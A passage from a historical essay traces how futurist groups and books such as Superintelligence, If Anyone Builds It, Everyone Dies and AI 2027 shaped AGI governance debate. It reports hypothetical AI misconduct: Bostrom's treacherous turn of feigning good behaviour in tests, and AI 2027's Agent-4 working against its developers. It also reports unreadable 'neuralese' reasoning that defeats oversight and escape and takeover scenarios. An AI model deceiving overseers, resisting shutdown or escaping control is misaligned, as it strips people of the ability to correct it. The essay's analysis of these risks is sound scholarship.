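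The project then studied how governments might manage the arrival of AGI. *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (Wood, 2025) describes the work behind Glenn's book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. Wood helped write 22 questions and conducted some of the interviews. The project collected the views of 55 experts and other prominent thinkers from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia.

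The project then ran a Delphi study on possible solutions, in which people answer questions separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. This was a "real-time" version, so participants saw new answers as they arrived. The study had 229 participants, counting anyone who answered at least one question. The chairs of the project's 70 branches also commented. Glenn gathered opinions from many more countries than any transhumanist conference had, and he kept contradictory proposals in the book.

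Glenn argued that discussions of present-day AI repeatedly push AGI aside, and that governments should treat it as a separate problem. In May 2025 a panel of experts that he chaired delivered a report on AGI to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. The panel included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It recommended that the Assembly hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures:

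- an observatory to track progress and give early warnings;
- a system for certifying that AGI is safe;
- an international convention;
- a UN agency for AGI.

The report gave Glenn's ideas a route to the United Nations, but former presidents of the General Assembly cannot commit it to anything. Csaba Kőrösi, a former president, praised the book. Two members of the panel, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, also praised it, but their praise is not independent evidence of its influence. Wood hoped that diplomats would put AGI on the agenda for the Assembly's meeting of world leaders in September 2025. Every country's officials would then have had to consult experts to prepare a position.

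It is difficult to say how much of this was due to Wood. He influenced the questions and heard some of the answers directly, but Glenn led the study. Bengio and Russell had warned the public about advanced AI before they joined the panel.

Wood's priorities also changed while he worked on the study, perhaps because of it. By August 2025 he wanted a worldwide pause on any new type of AI that might lead to self-improving AGI, whereas he had previously thought the main task was to govern AGI as it appeared. He put the chance of such a pause at about two-thirds, though one person who replied to him online put it at 1%. He gave a one-in-twelve chance that the world would be much the same in 2045.

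This disagreement matters less to the case for a pause than it might seem. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% with a pause and 60% without one. The total risk is then about 33% on Wood's estimate and almost 60% on the commenter's, but on either estimate a pause would reduce the risk by 40 percentage points if it happened. People who think a pause is very unlikely may reasonably work on something else, but they have not shown that a pause would be a bad policy.

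Wood compared the problem with the arms race of the 1980s, when research on nuclear winter helped to change the minds of American and Soviet leaders. He also pointed out that only a few companies provide essential services for making the most advanced chips, so governments could apply controls to them. He expected small laboratories to lack the computing power to reach a dangerous level first. Bill Trowbridge raised the harder problem that nobody can say exactly where better AI ends and AGI begins, so developers may keep improving AI until they have built AGI. Wood replied that campaigners had made a good start on defining the boundary, but he also listed the definition among the difficulties of a pause.

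### The September 2026 conference

On 19 and 20 September 2026, London Futurists and the IEET held a free conference at London South Bank University. The IEET wanted it to "chart a global technoprogressive policy agenda". Wood is on the IEET's board, so the partnership does not show that his ideas had spread to a separate organisation.

London Futurists' page for *The Technoprogressive Opportunity* listed 19 talks, six of which mentioned AI in their titles. Mark Robinson of Oxford University spoke on a future international AI agency, and the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson on the race between AI companies. Laiba Rehman of PauseAI UK spoke on how she came to campaign against extinction risk, the subject closest to Wood's own concern. Other speakers covered democracy, economics, ageing and the environment. In the spring, London Futurists had suggested "AI misalignment: how bad could things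 get?" as a theme, but no talk had that title.

The event page listed 160 attendees, about as many as at EXTRO-5 in 2001. London Futurists had offered 200 places at £35 each for an earlier conference with the British Transhumanist Party. Even when free, the group's conferences have stayed small compared with the Singularity Summits.

Two days before the conference, Wood wrote in *The vital foundation* (2026) that after 20 years of defending the word "transhumanism" he was about to accept that "this battle is lost". He thought too many people in and around the movement behaved as its critics said. He preferred "technoprogressive" and proposed a set of shared ethical commitments under that name, starting from the ideas that technology can transform people's lives and that people also need good institutions and a healthy culture. As with the IEET's journal, the change of label will make his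 influence harder to trace.

### How the Foresight Institute came to AI

The Foresight Institute had reason to think about AI from the beginning. Eric Drexler, who founded it with Christine Peterson and others in 1986, published *Engines of Creation* that year. The book was about building machines from individual molecules, but it also had a chapter on thinking machines. Drexler expected AI to bring nanotechnology sooner by automating engineering, and nanotechnology to make computers much faster. Anyone preparing for one technology therefore had to consider the other. By 2002 Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were leading discussions of the Singularity at a Foresight gathering.

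In 2017 the Foresight Institute began a series of workshops specifically on AGI. Its *Published report of 2019 AGI strategy meeting* describes how they developed. Participants in the first meeting drafted policy scenarios for different dates at which AGI might arrive. The 2018 meeting was about coordination, especially between the United States and China, and in 2019 participants looked for practical ways to cooperate.

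Which policies are useful depends on how soon AGI arrives. If it is 30 years away, a government can train researchers and negotiate a treaty, but with only three years, the government may have to rely on existing laws and the companies that already have the necessary computers.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) concentrated on three "high-risk scenarios": cybersecurity, near-term problems with AI, and cooperation before AGI arrives. These are closer to areas of risk than to alternative futures, because all three could matter in the same world. Allison Duettmann, who works for the institute, wrote that the meeting made some recommendations for further study but was mainly meant to start a discussion, not to reach agreement.

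*Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2018) has ten authors. Three came from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which both focus on existential risk. The others included university researchers and people from software companies. None listed a government or a Chinese institution as an affiliation, which is a serious gap in a paper about great powers. The author list may leave out people who attended. Still, a plan for cooperation between two governments is more useful if people who know what each government would accept help write it.

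The institute invited representatives of major AI companies and safety organisations, along with policy specialists, to the 2019 meeting. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2019) summarises the sessions and lists next steps for each topic. The rule makes it easier for company employees to speak frankly, but readers cannot tell whether a proposal came from someone with the power to carry it out.

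The Foresight Institute later turned to technical work. It held meetings on cryptography, security and AI in 2022 and 2023, and began giving grants for projects in those areas. It also funds work on futures with many powerful AIs instead of one. The grants give it a way to act on its ideas that London Futurists does not have.

### Two hopeful futures

In 2025 the Foresight Institute published AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios for the period to 2035. It wanted to get people to discuss a wider range of futures and to show what it would take to reach them. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after interviewing experts, and revised them through several rounds of comments.

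In the Tool AI scenario, people use powerful systems that remain under human control. In the other, d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many independent groups speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software. d/acc resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, with more emphasis on preventing the concentration of power. The table gives an assumption that each scenario depends on and a reason it might fail, both inferred from the basic ideas.

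| | Tool AI | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| **Who holds power** | The people who control the tools | Many separate groups |
| **Necessary assumption** | Developers refrain from building highly autonomous AI | Protective technology improves faster than the means of attack |
| **Why it might fail** | A company or country that breaks ranks gains an advantage | Attackers can use widely available technology too |

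Vinge's argument that each advance in automation is too valuable for competitors to give up is an objection to the Tool AI scenario. Developers already build AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the scenario now requires them to change direction. The d/acc scenario depends less on restraint, but good defences in most fields may not be enough if an attacker needs only one weak point. If ten independent defences each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%.

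The two futures are also compatible, because one mainly concerns how much AI systems do by themselves, and the other concerns who develops technology and for what purpose. A world could have both controllable tools and decentralised power, or neither. To test a policy, a planner would also need at least one future in which things go badly. Petrini and Erkers chose two futures that they considered worth aiming for, so their approach is closer to the French school of scenario planning than to Shell's. Wood's story of 2036 has the opposite limitation, because it describes only a disaster.

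The list of contributors creates a similar problem, because supporters can explain an idea well but are less likely to find its worst faults. The Foresight Institute names 13 people who gave interviews or comments on d/acc, including Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who invented the term. The institute states that the contributors did not necessarily endorse the result.

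AI Pathways improved on More's scenarios by letting readers put probabilities on parts of the stories and check them later. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* announced a set of questions about key milestones in each future on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The institute also offered $5,000 in prizes for comments, which rewards good reasoning before anyone knows the outcome but may also reward arguments that merely sound convincing.

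### Who took part, and who used the results

| Project | People involved | Written result | Link to officials or developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Futurists | Anyone who signs up, with invited speakers | Recordings, essays and the syllabus | Politicians and company staff as podcast guests |
| Millennium Project | 55 experts and 229 online participants | Glenn's book | Glenn also chaired the panel that reported to former General Assembly presidents |
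| Foresight workshops | Invited AI and policy specialists | White papers and lists of next steps | AI companies sent representatives in 2019 |
| AI Pathways | Two writers and the experts they consulted | Two scenarios and forecasting questions | Contributors included people from DeepMind and Microsoft Research |

London Futurists was the easiest to join, but its meetings rarely had to produce a common document. Foresight's workshops brought in people closer to AI development and left a written record, but they excluded the public. The Millennium Project combined a broad group with a structured method and came closest to an official audience. These links are not evidence that a government or company changed a decision as a result. For example, a DeepMind employee who comments on a scenario does not commit DeepMind to using it.

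Scenarios can have a more direct role when officials write their own. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared *AI Scenarios 2030* with the AI Security Institute, the technology ministry and outside experts. It wants all government departments to use the scenarios as a "shared baseline" when they plan for AI, and its staff offer to help. Foresight published *AI Pathways* for anyone who wanted to criticise or develop it, whereas GO-Science already knew which organisations would need its scenarios and what they would use them for.

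## Successors: Superintelligence, MIRI's book and AI 2027

Three later works reached a mass audience, as Kurzweil had, but with a warning instead of his hopeful message: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the online scenario *AI 2027* (2025). Bostrom and Yudkowsky had debated AI on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, but readers of these works did not have to know or care about transhumanism. Many of the people who wrote, funded or praised the works do not call themselves transhumanists.

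### The Future of Humanity Institute

The journalist Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave Oxford University more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of the money started Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, with enough to employ a few people for three years.

The institute had strong ties to transhumanism at first. Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler were among Bostrom's early colleagues, and its main subject was the ethics of human enhancement. The staff also studied catastrophes such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts. When machine learning began to improve quickly in the early 2010s, they largely wound down the work on enhancement and turned to AI.

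The institute also attracted people with other backgrounds. Toby Ord, one of the first recruits, helped found effective altruism, whose donors later paid for much of the work on AI risk. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at the institute before they helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. According to Ough, every major large language model now depends on this method. Farman's description of the institute as a transhumanist think tank therefore fits its early years better than its final years.

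The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the extropians' list in the 1990s. The email damaged his reputation, but the conflict with the faculty was already under way by then.

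### What Bostrom kept and what he left out

Bostrom had set out to write a book about catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. He kept many ideas from his transhumanist writing, including Good's intelligence explosion, uploading and differential technological development. He also discussed Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more.

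In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom left out the transhumanist movement and most of its hopes for longer life. He avoided the word "Singularity" because he thought it had acquired utopian associations. He also corrected a weakness in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, where he had advised people to promote friendly AI once machines approached human ability. In the book, he wanted mathematicians and philosophers to start work on the control problem immediately.

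His view of badly chosen goals had changed too. In 1998 he could hardly imagine why anyone would build a machine that only wanted park benches. In 2003 he described an AI that is told to increase a paperclip factory's output and turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. In the book he argued that such cases should be taken seriously because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and because Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources applies to nearly all goals.

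Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn". A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well, because people would otherwise shut it down. Once it is strong enough to resist, it no longer has that reason. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of good goals, which is a problem for any company that plans to release a system if it passes its tests.

For the speed of an intelligence explosion, he used a simple equation:

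d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is how hard it is to improve. Suppose the AI does most of the work itself, so that *O* grows in proportion to *I*. If *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* falls in proportion as *I* rises, the right-hand side becomes proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil had worked with both of these growth laws. Bostrom's version makes it easier to see what people are disagreeing about, because Hanson's point about easy improvements is a claim that *R* rises.

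The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Musk soon donated to the institute. Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Two months later, Altman and Musk announced that they were founding OpenAI. They had taken the danger seriously and decided to develop the technology themselves, so praise from such readers is poor evidence that they would slow its development.

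### MIRI returns to the public

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large AI training runs. MIRI had given up most public outreach in 2013 to work on mathematics. In early 2024 it reversed those priorities because its leaders doubted that anyone would learn to control superintelligence in time. It now aimed to persuade the major powers to stop developing frontier AI.

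Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue in four steps:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they cannot read off what it has come to want.
2. What a system wants can differ from what its training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people invented contraception.
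3. A superintelligence with such unintended goals would use resources that people need to live, and they could not stop it.
4. Developers can practise only on weaker systems, so their methods have to work the first time they face a stronger one.

Critics mostly attack the second and fourth steps. Developers can inspect and correct an AI far more directly than evolution could correct people, and if abilities grow gradually, developers may learn enough from each system to handle the next. The disagreement over the fourth step depends partly on how fast abilities grow, a question Hanson and Vinge failed to settle in 1998. The title also expresses more confidence than a four-step argument can easily support. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the whole argument at 66%, which is still an enormous risk.

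The middle of the book contains a scenario about an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that trained it and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares did not offer it as a forecast of how this would happen. They compared themselves to someone who watches a beginner play a chess champion and can be sure who will win without knowing the moves. They proposed a treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

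The book entered the *New York Times* bestseller lists, which shows strong early sales but not the total number sold. Its admirers included the actor Stephen Fry and the former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The *Guardian*'s reviewer found the argument clear, while *New Scientist*'s thought it fatally flawed. Stephen Marche, writing in the *New York Times*, compared the book to a Scientology manual.

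Marche's comparison resembles the old descriptions of the extropians as a cult. But even readers of the hostile reviews learned Yudkowsky and Soares's warning from the book's title. Most people who read about the Singularity Summits had learned about Kurzweil's hopes instead. The book's effect on policy is harder to find, since no major government has accepted anything close to the treaty.

### How *AI 2027* was written

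*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April 2025, tells a story about the next few years almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports on how the race for AGI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he had published a shorter scenario in which he foresaw models that reason in writing before they answer and American controls on chip exports.

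His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Lifland was a forecaster with one of the best records in RAND's public forecasting competition, and Larsen had done research at MIRI. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more readable. The others wrote on the website of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours".

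The AI 2027 team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, and then each later period in turn until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems and decide what each would do next. More than 100 people commented. Separate papers set out the team's estimates of when AI would automate coding, how quickly superintelligence would follow and what goals AI systems might develop.

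The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses each AI model to help develop the next.

| Date in the story | State of AI at OpenBrain | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top experts at running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a better coder than any person | 4 times |
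| June 2027 | AI does most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is a better researcher than any person | 50 times |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, if the race continues | Not given |

In the story, about half of normal progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from growth in computing power. Because computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, making algorithmic progress ten times as fast makes total progress only about five times as fast. Bottlenecks also limit what fast coders can do. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the world's best coders working at 30 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Similarly, if coding took three-quarters of a project's time, making it instantaneous would make the project only four times as fast, because the other quarter would take as long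 as before.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027, and the US and Chinese governments begin to treat AI as an arms race. A later model, Agent-4, has different goals from those OpenBrain intended and works against the company. In October a whistleblower reveals the problem, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

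In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on with quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models whose reasoning people can read. The United States also combines its companies' computing power to keep its lead over China. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls a superintelligence, which is close to Bostrom's fear that the first one might serve only a few people.

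The AI 2027 team reached the race ending by asking at each stage what would happen next. They wrote the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so having two endings does not mean they are equally likely.

### What was new about it

More's ten scenarios in 2009 had no dates or early signs. Kurzweil gave dates but explained little about how people might lose control. Kokotajlo and colleagues did both, and named a mechanism for many of the steps. For example, OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time or run in many copies and keeps the best answers (amplification), then trains the next model to produce them quickly (distillation), and repeats the process with the better model. DeepMind had used a similar method to train a program to play Go.

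Another mechanism concerns how AI reasons. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which researchers can check. In the story, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 pass long strings of numbers back to itself, a method called "neuralese". A written word carries about 17 bits of information, and the numbers could carry more than a thousand times as much, but people cannot read them. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected neuralese by April 2027. They wrote that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned mostly in honest English, bad goals would be easier to notice and the outlook would be better. More's grid included no comparable way to tell which future was arriving.

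The scenario's detail leaves it open to an objection Rayhawk and colleagues raised in 2009, that vivid stories seem more likely than they are. Lifland accepted part of this objection in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that specific hypotheses are useful even when any one of them is unlikely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four in five futures would be slower. The team also published probability distributions for its main dates, which Kurzweil had not done.

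In 2009 few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation, but by 2025 hundreds of millions had, so readers could also compare the first pages of the story with products they knew.

### Who read it

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's round-up of media and reactions. The team spoke at OpenAI and Harvard and appeared on programmes including a *New York Times* technology podcast and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. Other people turned the story into popular videos. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine examples, from mainstream news to blogs and the video site Bilibili. The AI Futures Project offers to run its tabletop exercise for other groups.

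Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* confirms that JD Vance, the US vice president, read AI 2027. Vance discussed it in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025. When asked whether the United States might pause if AI got out of control, he worried that China would not pause too. This is stronger evidence of reach than any transhumanist scenario had produced, because a senior official had read the story and was thinking about its central problem. But his reason for continuing was the same one that leads to disaster in the scenario's race ending.

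### The timeline model and its critics

The weakest part of the project was the model that predicted when AI would automate coding. It relied partly on METR's measurements of the "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since.

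In one version of the model, each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can do, took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, after which AI would be able to do tasks of any length. The starting horizon hardly matters, because infinitely many doublings make any horizon infinite. Critics who examined the code in 2025 objected that the model gave early dates even with absurdly short starting horizons. They also found that a curve on a widely shared graph did not come from the model.

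The team accepted several of these points. In July 2025 it published changes that moved the median date back by a year and a half, and in December it replaced the incorrect curve. The AI Futures Project also added a note to its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The team defended this by arguing that there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That is reasonable, but many readers had assumed from the graphs that the date was calculated.

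The title caused another misunderstanding. When the story appeared, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later because the possible later dates stretched over decades. When Kokotajlo moved his dates back, the press treated it as a retreat from 2027, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo replied that the team's dates had been later than 2027 from the start and were now "a bit longer still".

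His dates have since moved both earlier and later. The table combines figures from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

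| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |

In August 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, and his 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The width of that range shows how uncertain the forecast is, which a government would ignore if it planned only for the median date.

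### How the predictions fared

The scenario's predictions included dates and numbers, so the team could check them against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had placed the rise from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, a year that began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise would begin after 32 months instead of 21, and would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

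Progress on time horizons was slightly faster than the model's central path but only two-thirds as fast as the incorrect curve on the graph. The table includes a later revenue comparison from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Subject | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
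| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that overall progress was running at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Todd considered the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, had underestimated AI more than any other expert group he examined.

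Parts of the plot also came closer to reality than sceptics had expected. The forecasting company FutureSearch had given the original project a more cautious median estimate of 2032 for a superhuman coder. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of the company's forecasters compared the story with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This model had developed powerful hacking abilities as a side effect of getting better at coding, and Anthropic at first limited access to about 40 organisations. Much the same happens with OpenBrain's models in the story. However, China had played a much smaller part in real events than in the plot.

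These parallels are weaker evidence than the numbers, because a long story contains hundreds of details and a reader who looks for matches will find some. FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not measure how many details were right and moved its own median by only one year, to 2031.

The comparison changed again in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new calculation in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They used METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which attributed about 80% of a doubling to AI. On a logarithmic scale, this means AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which put its contribution five months ahead of the story. If nobody deliberately slowed down, all the forecasters now expected 2027 to bring a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI good enough for a company to do without human researchers.

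The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high. Tadepalli's lower estimate would put AI's share of the speed-up at less than 1.4-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many people remained sceptical of the shorter timelines, but he also describes a warning from Paul Christiano that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.

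### From a warning to a plan

Kokotajlo and colleagues had written that *AI 2027* was a prediction, not a recommendation. On 9 July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean, Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". *Plan A* proposes that the United States, China and other major powers agree to a slowdown that each side could verify, so that superintelligence would not arrive before 2040. Several companies in several countries would improve AI slowly, over perhaps a decade, instead of racing in secret.

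Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check the companies' safety claims, but rivals could also learn how to train a similar model. In November the team warned that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher. Publishing such methods before countries can verify a slowdown may speed up the race, but rivals would gain little by copying methods published afterward.

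Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop superintelligence research, while the AI Futures Project wants to slow it down and use the time to make AI safe. Both proposals require an agreement between rival powers. Kokotajlo did not expect an easy reception, but he said it was still good to recommend what would work "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

According to the AI Futures Project, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026. In November the team proposed smaller steps, including having companies verifiably disclose how they use their computing power and slow progress by moving some of it to other uses.

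Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of how much computing power that would take. In his formula, software progress depends on research computing raised to the power 0.45. If research labour stayed the same, a company would have to cut its research computing by a factor of about 3.2 (1.7^(1/0.45)) to cancel a 1.7-fold speed-up. That means moving more than two-thirds of that computing to other work, and its competitors would have to do the same.

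## How far the ideas travelled, and who can take credit

Congressional staff and leading AI researchers had heard of the Singularity almost twenty years before JD Vance read *AI 2027* in 2025. They mostly knew the idea from Ray Kurzweil, and most of the researchers who examined it then were unconvinced.

### Congress, engineers and AI researchers, 2007 to 2009

The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007) is a 20-page staff study for the US Congress. It lists four generations of nanotechnology products and adds a possible fifth, under the heading "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". It cites Kurzweil's 2005 book and sets out three assumptions behind the idea: that competition would keep driving technology forward, that intelligent machines would make discoveries too complex for people, and that technology could solve problems such as scarcity and illness. It leaves out the danger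 that people might lose control of the machines.

The staff also wrongly claimed that the growth rate of every exponential curve eventually becomes "almost infinite". An exponential has a constant growth rate, so if computing power doubles every two years, it will still be doubling every two years a century later. The staff were more careful about the practical effects, and expected daily life to change much more slowly than science because firms had taken over a decade to get from replacing typewriters to reorganising their supply chains around the internet. Max More had made much the same point to Vinge in 1998.

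The study is weak evidence of official interest. Its sponsor, Jim Saxton, belonged to the minority party. According to the Foresight Institute's *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology*, a single economist, Joseph V. Kennedy, apparently wrote it, so the whole passage could reflect one economist's reading of Kurzweil. Kurzweil himself told a House committee in 2003, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, that people could not simply give up nanotechnology, as Bill Joy wanted, because it was not a single field.

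In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineering association IEEE, published a special report on the Singularity. Vinge described signs that would show whether it was coming. Robin Hanson argued that machines able to do most human work could cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 15 years to between a week and a month. Rodney Brooks expected more gradual change, and John Horgan thought neuroscientists were still far from understanding how a brain produces a mind. Several of the magazine's writers also took part in the Singularity Summits, but it gave engineers a better debate than most newspaper readers got from those events.

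The most important early response came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. AAAI asked the panel to examine "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. After months of discussion by email and phone, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

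In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Some members still wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and study different versions of it. The panel agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

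The report is good evidence that Kurzweil's ideas had reached the panel. Some panelists thought non-experts felt urgency about AI, and the report gave his book and forthcoming film as examples. The Singularity Institute had made much less of an impression. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view but attributed the fear of catastrophe to popular novels and films. They did not mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom, although both had been writing about the danger for years.

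The panel judged short-term risks better than long-term ones. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to create malware that learned about its targets, and it wanted machines to explain their reasoning and goals more clearly. It was reassured about the long term partly because progress in AI had been "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress was a reason to expect superintelligence later, but it was little evidence of whether people could control it.

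### Why researchers took another look

About five years later, in the slides for his talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, and he thought the main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades developing methods for planning and reasoning, but a robot that couldn't recognise its surroundings could make little use of them.

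Deep learning had made the difference. Its core ideas dated from the 1980s, but it needed far more data and computing power than were then available, and many researchers had abandoned it. Selman took its success as support for Hans Moravec's view that progress in AI depends mainly on hardware. He also noted that companies such as Google and Facebook were investing on a scale new to the field.

Selman's account is valuable because he had co-chaired the sceptical panel. He credited the change to progress in AI and did not mention Kurzweil's books or the Summits. Yet one of the safeguards he suggested was "Friendly AI by design", which he attributed to Stuart Russell. Selman, a leading researcher, used the term "Friendly AI" without mentioning Yudkowsky, who had made it known more than a decade earlier.

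The slides also show how the two explanations overlap. They are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, whose founders include Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, both of whom had spoken at Singularity Summits. Selman changed his mind because of machine perception, but former Summit speakers had helped create a place where he could discuss the consequences.

### A lecture and a resignation

By autumn 2026, AI companies' staff were using this vocabulary in public. On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He published the text as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026).

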